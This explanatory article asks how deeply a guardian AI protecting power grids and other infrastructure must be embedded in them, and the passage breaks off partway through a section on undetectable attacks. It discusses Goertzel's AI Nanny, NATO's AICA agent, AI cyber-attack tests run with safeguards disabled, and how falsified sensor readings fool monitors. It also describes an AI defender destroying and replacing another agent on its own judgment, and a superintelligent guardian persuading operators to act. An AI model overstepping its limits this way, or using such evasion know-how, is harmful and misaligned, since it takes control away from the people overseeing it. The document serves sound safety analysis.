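# Whether an AI that protects infrastructure must be deeply embedded in it

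## The guardian AI and the dilemma about access

A guardian AI is an AI system with the ongoing task of protecting society's essential systems, such as power grids, water supplies and communication networks, from attack, sabotage or hostile AI. Computers now run most of these systems. The idea comes mainly from writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, although the security software that already monitors many utilities' networks does a limited form of the same job.

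The hard design question is how much access the guardian should have. It is hard to see how it could defend a power grid that it can neither monitor nor act on. But if it can monitor and act on every part of the grid, a mistake it makes or an intruder who takes it over could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a well-known early description of such a system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He proposed an AI that would keep the planet under control for a while, to give people time before the Singularity to work out how to make it go well. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

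Goertzel's case for the nanny starts from three claims about technology: halting its advance is impractical, small groups can do ever more damage with ever less money and skill, and people are losing the ability to monitor what everyone is building. Goertzel adds that a nanny would be far easier to engineer than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity, and that a permanent freeze on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel concludes that trying to build the nanny is "probably a good idea", but admits disliking it.

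The list describes a nanny smarter than people by roughly the margin that separates people from apes. It would be connected to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge force of robots, with links to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its job would also be wider than a guardian's, since it would have mandates to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

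Goertzel proposed writing the nanny's limits into its goals. It would be strongly inhibited from altering those goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or taking any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years (an arbitrary number, as Goertzel admits), it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

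All of these limits apply to the nanny's goals rather than to which machines it can reach, so they depend on getting the goals right. Goertzel concedes that specifying those goals is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He comes closest to a rule about access when he recommends getting a feel for how the nanny behaves before giving it too much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the nanny starts work, when nobody can undo the mistake.

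Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that the nanny would be the easier project. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for humanity. If they are right, the argument can't rely on the nanny being easier to build. Goertzel returned to the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which also allows for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

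In the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a much less intrusive guardian, called the gatekeeper. As Conn (2017) summarizes it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, the gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to interfere as little as necessary while preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence. People in this scenario live among helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, and technological progress stalls permanently. The gatekeeper does not cure diseases or hand out resources. It would presumably also ignore a saboteur who blacked out a city, unless the blackout helped someone create a rival superintelligence.

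The gatekeeper doesn't necessarily need less access than the nanny, even though it rarely interferes. To avoid missing a hidden project anywhere on Earth, it might have to watch nearly as much as the nanny does and be able to act in nearly as many places. Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "protector god", also combines discreet intervention with extensive access. In Conn's summary, it intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, yet it is close to omniscient and omnipotent. Infrastructure's exposure to a guardian AI therefore depends on how much the AI can reach, not on how often it acts.

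### How computers run a substation

An AI's "reach" is easier to understand in the case of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, motor or switch) changes the process accordingly. NIST counts building automation as OT, so Goertzel's nanny would have had direct access to OT from the start.

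An electrical distribution substation contains many such loops. It joins high-voltage transmission lines to the medium-voltage lines that run to towns and neighborhoods. Sistrunk's *Cyber-Attacks on Electric Transmission and Distribution Substations* explains the equipment for outsiders. The example of a single fault can show most of that equipment at work.

Suppose a tree falls across one of the outgoing lines and the current surges. Instrument transformers in the yard reduce the current and voltage to levels that delicate equipment can measure. A protective relay, nowadays a small computer in the substation's control house, detects the fault and sends a trip command to a circuit breaker, which is a large switch. The breaker opens and the line goes dead before the surge can wreck the expensive equipment. A bank of batteries supplies the power for all this. Then the remote terminal unit (RTU),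 the substation's main controller, reports the open breaker to a distant control center, where an operator can send commands back.

The relay acts without waiting for the control center. NIST notes that most such devices have local programming that lets them do this, and gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control center might poll its field sites. The operator may well learn of the fault after the relay has dealt with it.

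Engineers usually describe this hierarchy with the Purdue model, which dates from the 1990s and sorts equipment into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the office network at the top. Martin, Chanoski and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Architectures as a Means of Influencing Electric Energy Operational Technology*, list its weaknesses for the power grid. The model was not designed for cybersecurity or electricity, it assumes a process in one location, and it focuses on devices at the expense of the information that passes between them. They wrote for a US Energy Department task force that adapted the model to the grid. The levels below follow the substation profile in SEI ETF's *Reference Architecture for Electric Energy OT and Accompanying Profiles* (2022).

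| Level | What it contains | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Breakers, instrument transformers, sensors | Equipment measures and switches the current |
| 1 | Protective relays, bay controllers | Devices respond to local conditions |
| 2 | RTU, gateways, local operator screens | The site collects its data and exchanges it with the control center |
| 3 | Control center servers, operator and engineering workstations | Staff supervise many sites |
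| 4 | Business servers, office computers, email | The company does its planning and administration |
| 5 | Internet and cloud services | Vendors monitor equipment remotely and supply software updates |

The boundaries between levels are partly conventional. For instance, joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, puts RTUs at level 1. In the SEI ETF design, a buffer network, typically with a firewall on each side, separates the physical plant (levels 0 to 2) from the control center. Similar buffers separate the control center from the offices and the offices from the internet.

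Under this plan, an intruder from the internet must cross three buffers to reach a relay. But real sites have other entry points. NIST observes that field sites often have their own remote-access connection so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment without traveling.

An attack in Poland on December 29, 2025 took place near the bottom of the hierarchy, at substations that connect renewable energy farms to the grid. Such sites typically have no staff and are managed remotely. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, the attackers got into the internal network and targeted controllers, operator screens, protection relays and network equipment. They damaged firmware (the software inside the devices), deleted files and released malware that wipes data. Security Affairs reports in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications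 at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* that the sites lost contact with the grid operator, which could no longer control them remotely, but kept producing electricity throughout.

### Four measures of embedding

Embedding is how deep a defender sits inside the system it protects. People often talk about it as a single quantity, with a sealed-off adviser at one end and an all-controlling overseer at the other. That runs together four things that can vary separately:

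- what the defender can read, meaning observe without changing anything;
- what it can change, whether by altering settings, sending commands or replacing software;
- whether it sits in the path, so that commands, traffic or current must pass through it to take effect;
- whether service stops without it.

A security camera in the substation yard and a fuse on one of the lines show the contrast. The camera records everything in view but changes nothing, and no customer notices if it breaks. The fuse responds only to the current in its own wire, and all it can do is melt. But all the current on that line passes through it, so the line goes dead if someone takes it out. Ranking one as "more embedded" than the other would be pointless. Other equipment in and around the substation combines these properties in other ways.

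| | Reads | Can change | In the path? | Does service stop without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Everything in view | Nothing | No | No |
| Fuse | Current in one wire | One circuit, once | Yes | Yes, on that line |
| Protective relay | Current and voltage on its own equipment | One breaker, or a few | No | No, but the equipment loses protection |
| Firewall at the site's edge | Traffic crossing the boundary | Which messages get through | Yes | Remote control may stop; power keeps flowing |
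| Control center server | Data from many sites | Breakers and settings at many sites | Yes, for remote commands | Remote control stops; local devices carry on |

The relay is the most relevant row for anyone designing a guardian. It can cut off power to a neighborhood, but the current does not flow through it, and the lights stay on if it stops working. The control center server can affect far more of the grid, yet the Polish sites kept generating power without their link to the grid operator.

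Security products differ in the same way. Martin and colleagues distinguish intrusion detection, which identifies an attack in progress, from intrusion prevention, which also acts against it. Both may read the same traffic, but only prevention needs the power to change something or a position in the traffic's path.

Goertzel's nanny scores close to the maximum on how much it can read and how much it can change. The essay leaves open whether the world's commands would have to pass through the nanny, and whether cities would lose power if it stopped. These omissions matter because the measures correspond to different kinds of failure. A guardian that stops working does damage if commands have to pass through it or if service depends on it. If it instead keeps working but does the wrong thing, it does damage in proportion to what it can change, even if nobody needed it.

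### The dilemma in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the worry about access can take the form of an argument:

1. Some attacks on essential systems will succeed unless a guardian AI stops them.
2. A guardian AI can stop an attack only if it has access to the place where the attack happens.
3. Access to that place lets the guardian's own failure reach the system.
4. So infrastructure is either exposed to its attackers, because the guardian lacks access, or tied to its guardian, because the guardian has it.

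"Failure" here includes a crash, a false alarm that the guardian acts on, an attacker seizing the guardian's controls and, for a superintelligent guardian, goals that turn out to be wrong. Even ordinary software can cause a widespread crash. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers across many industries.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them, and each can be disputed.

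Premise 1 assumes that stopping the attacks requires a guardian. Engineers might instead change the infrastructure so that an intruder can do little harm even after getting in. For example, the US law behind the SEI ETF directed the task force to evaluate analog and nondigital control systems, along with physical controls, as ways to isolate and defend the grid's most critical systems.

Premise 2 depends on the phrase "the place where the attack happens", which could refer to more than one place. The Polish attackers had to get into the internal network before they could damage any relays, so a defender at the network's entrance might have stopped them without having access to the relays. Or the guardian might only raise the alarm and leave the response to people who have their own access.

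Premise 3 treats access as one thing, but the four measures divide it into several. If the guardian reads the substation's data over a one-way link, whose hardware lets data out of the substation's network but not in, a crash or a bad command on the guardian's side has no electronic route back. The guardian can still affect the substation through its operators, who may act on what the guardian reports. That influence looks limited with today's software, but a superintelligence might have much more, because if it understood the operators well enough, it could give them a convincing reason to open a breaker.

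A critic could also accept all three premises and dispute how bad the conclusion is. "Tied to its guardian" could mean that a failure of the guardian blacks out a country, or that it trips one breaker that a technician closes an hour later. NIST advises designing OT so that it can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation. A grid that could do this would survive the loss of its guardian, unless the guardian's last commands had already wrecked the equipment.

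## Why a defender might have to live inside the system

The second premise of the dilemma is that a guardian AI must be present where an attack happens. A group of military researchers has gone further and argued for a resident defender, which runs permanently inside the system it protects. They also described in unusual detail what such a defender would need and what it might break.

NATO set up a group in 2016 to study software that could fight malware (hostile software) largely on its own. This work led to the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a general plan from which member countries could build compatible versions. Kott, Théron and colleagues issued a major revision in September 2019. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built an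 agent with the abilities they described.

### The situation AICA is designed for

Kott and colleagues start with a single vehicle, ship or drone in wartime. Its onboard computers are connected to sensors and to the devices that move it, and at least one computer is known or suspected to be infected with malware. Normally the sensors would send data to a central site, where experts with powerful software would find the malware and remove it remotely. But the enemy may be jamming the radio, or the vehicle may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew has neither the training nor the time to hunt for malware, and a drone has no crew, so software on the vehicle itself has to do it.

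In one example, the malware arrives on maintenance equipment that technicians plug into a parked vehicle. It infects the computer that manages the vehicle, then scans the internal network for other computers to attack. The agent on the first computer detects the scan and warns the agents on the others. When the malware alters a configuration file on a second computer, the agent there reports the change, and the agent on the radio system rejects all further changes made without special privileges. The agents then cut their computers off from one another and start repairs.

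In this situation, the agent must stay on the vehicle permanently and hide from the malware, which will try to destroy it. It must be able to observe all relevant traffic and influence every computer it protects, including those inside sensors and actuators. When necessary, it must work without outside support. It must also be able to delete or quarantine software on its own authority, within rules of engagement set by humans. Human controllers should be able to observe, direct and modify it, but only when circumstances permit.

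AICA therefore needs nearly the maximum on two of the four measures of embedding, which are how much a defender can read and how much it can change. The requirements don't make commands pass through the agent or make the vehicle depend on it to run. A vehicle could keep running if its AICA stopped working, though the AICA could still disable the vehicle by misjudging the situation.

An appendix to the NATO report, taken from a paper by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, recommends running the agent outside the computer's operating system, because malware that controls the operating system can feed false information to any program running on it. The agent also needs to inspect the computer's files, which a sensor elsewhere on the network couldn't do. The appendix therefore puts the agent on the same physical device as the operating system, with a hardware separation between them. This reason for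 living inside the system doesn't depend on jamming or speed, so it would apply to an office computer as much as to a tank.

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes an agent with five functions. It first senses its surroundings and compares what it finds with known patterns to work out whether something is wrong. Next it plans several possible responses and selects one, dropping the parts that don't fit the situation and adding precautions. If it can't reach a satisfactory conclusion alone, it negotiates a joint one with other agents or a command center. It then executes the plan, monitoring whether each step worked and how it affected the system. Finally, it learns from the outcome. Kott contrasts this agent with most current security tools, which mainly watch and leave complicated responses and all recovery to people.

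### Twenty-eight seconds with one agent

The same appendix, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", follows an agent named Blue-17 as it defends a small device, such as an Android phone, against malware named Red-35.

| Seconds elapsed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 is monitoring traffic and scanning logs |
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets onto the device, and Blue-17 misses it |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins its work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
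| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks its command center for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, it asks two neighboring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | It gives up waiting for them |
| 12 | It blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A late reply arrives from Blue-23, with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | It installs a copy of itself in Blue-23's place |

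The durations are invented to show the order of events and don't represent the speed of any real software. Blue-17 suspects a compromise almost at once, then spends most of the time before it acts waiting for others to confirm the diagnosis. A defender that lives on the device can still be slow if it asks for a second opinion first. Blue-17 has good reason to ask, since it isn't sure that it has identified an attack. It also starts with a mild response because of this uncertainty, confining Red-35 to a decoy environment where it can watch what the malware does.

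Its second move is far more drastic. Because of one badly signed message, it wipes out another device's defender and replaces it. Elsewhere in the report, Kott and colleagues allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent lives, so this would have to fall under their exception for agents that copy themselves to friendly machines in rare, well-specified conditions. If malware had taken over Blue-17 instead of Blue-23, the same procedure might spread the compromised agent. The appendix requires cryptographic authentication before one agent can overwrite another, and suggests that several devices might have to approve the move first. That approval would be hard to get in this scenario, where nobody answers.

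Kott and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee that the agent's actions will keep friendly computers and their data available and intact. An action may "break" the computer it was meant to protect, disable important software or delete important data. The developers would try to minimize this risk, and commanders would have to weigh the remaining risk against the death and destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. In his later account, Kott adds that in exceptional cases the agent could, as a last resort, call a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

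The people who make the best case for a resident defender accept the third premise of the dilemma, that a defender with access can spread its failures to the system. They think the access is worth that risk in a war.

### From a military vehicle to a power grid

Kott thinks much of the argument also holds for civilian systems such as self-driving cars and industrial robots. Experts are scarce everywhere, and sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking a machine's link to its monitoring center. Some of the argument's assumptions fit a power grid better than others.

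The assumption that malware is already inside extends easily to civilian infrastructure. The attackers in Poland reached the controllers and relays of working energy sites. In the United States, CISA ran the same mock attack against two organizations at once, a government services body and a water and wastewater operator. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), CISA's team took over both organizations' entire Windows networks and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. An obvious civilian counterpart to the infected maintenance equipment is the laptop that a technician carries from one substation to the next.

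The battlefield assumption that nobody can help applies partly to substations. Many have no staff on site, and an attacker can cut them off deliberately, as happened in Poland. But a utility doesn't need to keep radio silence, and it knows where its substations are, so it can send a technician. Isolation might last for a whole mission on a battlefield, but at a substation it would more likely last for some hours, unless the attacker hit so many sites that the utility ran out of technicians.

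The estimate of what happens if the defender does nothing carries over least. The crew of a vehicle under fire may die, while the Polish sites kept producing electricity. Where the physical process can run safely by itself for a few hours, waiting does little harm, and a mistaken deletion looks worse by comparison. Delay is more dangerous in other processes, such as treating drinking water, where a pump that adds chemicals can do harm quickly if someone changes its dose.

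The military setting also makes it easier to justify a defender that copies itself, which civilian engineers would question. Security experts have long objected to "good viruses", helpful programs that spread by themselves. Kott and colleagues reply that AICA would copy itself only under explicit conditions and between authorized machines, and that the objections don't apply in military environments. A power company could use only the first argument, and Kott's 2023 chapter, which includes civilian examples, drops the second. A company would also want to know exactly what software runs on its relays. The defender could still hide from malware, but its owners would have to be able to find it.

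### The time condition

Suppose the links do work and the experts are at their desks. A resident defender might still be necessary because people are too slow. For any defense to succeed, this condition must hold:

*detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm*

Detection time runs from the start of the attack until someone or something raises the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm to an approved response, and action time from the approval until the response takes effect. Time to harm also runs from the start of the attack. The condition does not require the defender to be in a particular place or to be intelligent.

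*Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) compares the speed of an AI attacker with that of a traditional security team. The team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval of a response. The AI attacker had achieved "full domain compromise", meaning control of the organization's whole Windows network, in six minutes. Medairy and Turner write for the consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells defenses against AI attackers, and the figures come from research for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates such attackers.

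If losing the Windows network counts as the harm, the condition fails, because the 45-minute decision alone takes 39 minutes longer than the six available. If software made the decision immediately, detection and action could take up to six minutes combined.

But an attacker who controls the Windows network still has to cross into operational technology, find the right breakers and open them to cause a blackout. If that took another hour, an illustrative figure, the time to harm would be 66 minutes, and the same slow team would have 21 minutes left to detect the attack and act. Whether people are fast enough can therefore depend on which harm is measured, and the figure a vendor quotes may be for a harm that matters less to a grid operator than a blackout.

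The 45 minutes mostly reflects how one kind of organization makes decisions, and other human teams do better. In CISA's exercise, the staff of one organization caught the first piece of malware and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. CISA's team still gained control of the Windows network, so quickly cutting off a few machines doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who finds another way in. The other organization never responded, because its staff missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones. Since they never detected the attack, even an instant decision would have made no difference.

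Medairy and Turner's own remedy is mostly to approve responses in advance. Software could quarantine suspicious files by itself, one person would confirm a step such as revoking someone's login, and people would still make the high-risk decisions but prepare for them beforehand. This removes most of the decision time in routine cases without putting an AI inside any controller.

### How fast AI attackers are

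Most of the recent evidence on the other side of the inequality comes from simulated networks called cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has one that imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by the institute's researchers, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the industrial system, the newest completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best run reached three. The models improved much more on a 32-step attack against a company network, from an average of 1.7 steps to 9.8 on the same computing budget.

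Those results are now out of date. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that had beaten the institute's hardest range. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research, so it isn't an industrial system. It had stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness planted for the models to find.

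GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. The times therefore leave out some of the work of getting in from outside. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. The older ranges had no active defenders either. According to the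 AI Security Institute, they also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

AI models moved much faster in an industrial test from October 2026, which Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory with real operational technology. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, found ways around obstacles and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Townsend's summary mentions no defending team, so the models may have faced no active opposition.

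Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in these results. According to ExecutiveBiz, the firm launched Guile, a product that lures AI attackers toward decoys, alongside a report on the danger from AI-enabled attacks. The laboratory result may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone without a product to sell repeated it.

AI can also speed up the planning of an attack. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to produce complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while the strongest American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%. The models only had to produce a plan, so no defender could have interfered.

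A 45-minute approval process is too slow for an attack that takes 16 minutes, but leaves ample time to respond to one that takes 15 hours. The comparison is rough because the tests used different networks and goals, but it suggests that the time to harm depends on the target as well as the attacker. A well-secured network might give slow defenders many hours to respond if they notice the attack, though nobody knows yet how often they would. The models in Zero Energy had no human defenders to hide from, and an attacker who has to avoid detection may have to work more slowly. However, the median time fell by almost two thirds from one model to its successor, so today's 15-hour figure could be out of date by the time a utility finishes a plan based on it.

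### Speed without an AI inside

Fast attacks are a reason to use AI for defense, but they don't by themselves show that the AI must live inside the system. Scott Orton, who heads the security vendor Owl Cyber Defense, argues for AI defense on grounds of speed in CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*. Orton imagines an AI attack that manipulates a town's water valves and pumps in milliseconds, which a human team might not recognize for hours. An AI defense, Orton writes, could isolate the affected parts of the network in seconds.

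By those numbers, the AI defense would also be too late, because it responds in seconds and the commands take milliseconds. But heavy valves take time to move and pressure takes time to build, so a response within seconds might still succeed. A plain pressure-relief valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, might also work. In any case, Orton argues for strict, inspected boundaries around everything the AI can touch.

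A fast AI doesn't have to be on site either. If the link is working, a message can normally travel from a substation to a control center and back in well under a second. An AI at the control center could therefore react almost as fast as one in the substation, provided it received the data it needed. Being on site makes an AI meaningfully faster only if the link is slow, cut or under the attacker's control, so the argument from speed also depends on AICA's assumption about communications.

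For the fastest harms, the grid already has an answer. Protection relays, the devices that open a breaker when a tree falls on a line, satisfy the time condition with no AI, and many of them need no network either. A common type measures the current on its own line and waits for less time the larger the current is. One standard rule, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets the delay in seconds as

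*t* = *k* × 0.14 / ((*I* / *I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1)

where *I* is the measured current, *I*ₛ is the threshold above which the relay starts timing, and *k* is a setting that the engineer chooses. With *k* at 0.1, a current of twice the threshold trips the breaker after about 1 second, and a current of ten times the threshold after about 0.3 seconds. For the most severe faults, engineers can add a second rule with no deliberate delay. The relay then decides within a few hundredths of a second, the breaker takes a few hundredths more to open, and the whole response is over in roughly a tenth of a second.

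The relay can respond to the surge without identifying whether a storm or a saboteur caused it. An engineer worked out the response in advance, with time to test the settings and coordinate them with those of neighboring relays. Some relays exchange signals, for example with another relay at the far end of the line, but the basic kind needs only its own measurements and battery power.

Kott writes that when AICA has no time to reason, it may have to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules, which trigger a set action when the agent observes a particular condition. The resident AI would then behave much like a relay when speed matters most, and a utility could install the same rule without the AI.

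A relay's protection is narrow, however. If an intruder sends a valid command to open a breaker, customers lose power, but an overcurrent relay doesn't respond because there is no surge. It is designed to protect equipment and has no rule for keeping the power on. It also can't detect someone deleting files from a controller. Intruders can attack the relay itself, as they did in Poland, and relays that followed their settings correctly have sometimes made a blackout worse.

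The defense needs some judgment to cover these weaknesses, but that judgment doesn't have to be made within a tenth of a second. An AI outside the substation could study past incidents, look for dangerous combinations of commands and propose better settings, which engineers would test before loading them. If the AI loaded the settings itself, it would regain the power to change relays across the grid, and keeping it outside the substation would not protect anyone from its mistakes.

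The defender would still have to live inside the system in a smaller set of cases, where no simple local rule prevents the harm, a defender outside can't see enough or can't get a command through, and the damage is complete before a technician arrives. The Polish attack nearly meets all three conditions. The sites had no staff and no link to the operator, and no overcurrent relay could have stopped malware from wiping files or damaging firmware. A resident agent might have saved some of that equipment, though it would have needed the power to delete software from the same machines. The electricity kept flowing without a resident agent, but a cleverer attacker might look for a way to cut the supply that no fixed rule anticipates. The case for a resident defender grows stronger the more capable one expects attackers to be, up to superhuman ability.

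## What can be detected by watching alone

A defender doesn't have to be embedded in a system if it can recognize attacks from outside. The simplest outside defender only watches. It has read access but scores zero on the other three measures of embedding, which would make it the safest guardian AI to connect to a power grid. It would also miss some attacks, and control engineers have used an idealized model to work out which ones.

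### How a watch-only defender works

The defender first needs copies of what passes between the plant's computers. In its *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, compares ways to get these copies. A tap, a small device that technicians install on a network cable, can copy every packet of data. A mirror port is a socket on a network switch that repeats traffic from its other sockets. Technicians can turn on a mirror port without an outage, but it adds to the switch's workload and may lose a few packets. Installing a tap usually requires an outage, and some vendors don't know what would happen if the tap failed.

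Even passive monitoring affects the plant slightly. If collecting traffic would require a new switch, which adds a point of failure, NERC suggests using the firewall's logs instead.

The copies then leave through a one-way link, or data diode. In a typical design, a light source on the plant's side shines down an optical fiber to a light detector on the other side. The plant's end has no detector and the far end has no light source, so neither a software fault nor a stolen password would allow a signal back. The far end therefore can't confirm that a message arrived. Ordinary network connections depend on such confirmations, so a one-way link needs special software at both ends, and the sender may repeat data in case some gets lost.

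Finally, the defender compares the copies with a prediction. For network traffic, it can learn which machines normally exchange which messages and flag anything unusual, or search for patterns from known attacks. For the physical process, the prediction can come from equations. If a pump adds 50 liters a minute to a tank and customers draw 30, the tank should gain 20 liters a minute. The defender calculates the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction:

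*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*)

Here *y*(*k*) is the sensor's reading at step *k* and *ŷ*(*k*) is the predicted reading. The residual is never zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The defender raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold, set above what noise can plausibly explain. Lowering the threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms.

### Nuclear plants and the US grid

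Nuclear plants already use one-way links. *Cybersecurity*, a page from the US nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, says that hardware at each plant lets data flow out but not in. According to NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, some critical systems instead have an air gap, meaning no network connection. A trade body has reason to stress its members' security, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* confirms in more general terms that plants isolate their critical digital equipment from outside networks.

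EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, divides a plant's computers into those that operate it and those that monitor it and diagnose faults. Data passes from the first group to the second through one-way devices or analog signals. A watch-only guardian would fit easily among the monitoring computers, where engineers could update it as often as they liked without touching the reactor's controls. But the one-way link blocks only the electronic route back to the operating computers. People still carry laptops and memory sticks into plants, though NEI says plants strictly control these devices.

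The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a draft guide from June 2026, explains a newer alternative to the cybersecurity rule for large conventional reactors. The alternative also covers other reactor types. The NRC has also proposed revising its guide to the older rule. Neither guide is binding, and plants may comply with the rules in other ways.

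US regulators have made watching compulsory on the power grid, but utilities don't have to comply yet. In June 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a NERC standard, CIP-015-1, in Order 907. Earlier standards concentrated on the boundary around a utility's control network. According to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), they treated vendors and staff with authorized access as trustworthy, so an attacker who got in through one of them could move from machine to machine unobserved.

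Under the new standard, utilities must monitor traffic inside the boundary and evaluate anything unusual. They must also keep the relevant data and protect it from intruders who might try to delete it, but they don't have to block anything. NERC writes that utilities commonly set up this monitoring to be passive, and that many products are passive by design to nearly eliminate the risk to operations.

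FERC also ordered NERC to extend the standard to the computers that control access to the network and the buildings, since an attacker who takes these over can enter as a trusted user. The American Public Power Association reported FERC's approval of the resulting standard, CIP-015-2, in August 2026, and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the timetable.

| From October 1 of | What utilities must monitor |
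|---|---|
| 2028 | Control networks at the more important control centers (CIP-015-1) |
| 2029 | The access-control computers for those centers as well (CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1) |
| 2030 | Control networks at other medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as substations and power plants |
| 2031 | The access-control computers for those sites |

Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed. The company sells monitoring equipment, so it benefits when utilities feel pressure to act.

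Even in 2031, the standard will leave out much of the grid. It excludes sites that NERC classes as low-impact, and FERC's authority over the bulk power system doesn't extend to local distribution. The standard probably wouldn't cover small wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland, or many of the substations that serve towns.

The monitoring can also miss some activity. According to NERC, the software can analyze encrypted traffic only to a limited extent, and bursts of traffic can overwhelm it. False alarms are common until engineers tune the system. Utilities may also turn off some alarms during maintenance or bad weather, when harmless anomalies are more frequent, so a patient attacker could wait for a storm.

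The standard also doesn't require utilities to collect data from older serial cables or from "4–20 mA" circuits, in which a sensor reports its measurement as the strength of an electric current. In some plants those circuits carry the original readings, so a utility could comply fully, record every network message to a pump's controller, and still have no independent check on the water level.

### Attacks that produce normal readings

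Some attacks could escape a defender even if it received everything, including every sensor reading. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* exactly which attacks these are for linear systems, where the effects of separate causes add up.

They describe a plant by its state *x*, a list of quantities such as water levels or generator speeds, and its outputs *y*, the sensor readings. The attacker adds a signal *u*, which can push the physical process (a "state attack"), falsify the readings (an "output attack") or do both. An attack on a plant that starts in state *x*₁ is undetectable if there is some state *x*₂ for which

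*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*.

The left side is the readings during the attack. The right side is the readings the plant would give with no attack if it had started in state *x*₂. If the two match, a monitor that raises the alarm during the attack must also raise it in the attack-free case.

For example, a thief who drains water from a tank might also control its level gauge. If the thief adds the missing amount back to each reading, the gauge shows the level the tank would have had without the theft. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed an attack of this kind that steals water from a reservoir in a standard simulated water network.

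This limit doesn't depend on the monitor's intelligence. A superintelligent monitor would be no better than a simple program at catching the thief, because the readings are the same whether or not a theft occurs. It would need different data, such as a record of the thief's login or readings from a second gauge.

Monitors do differ in how hard they are to fool. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

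| Monitor | What it does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
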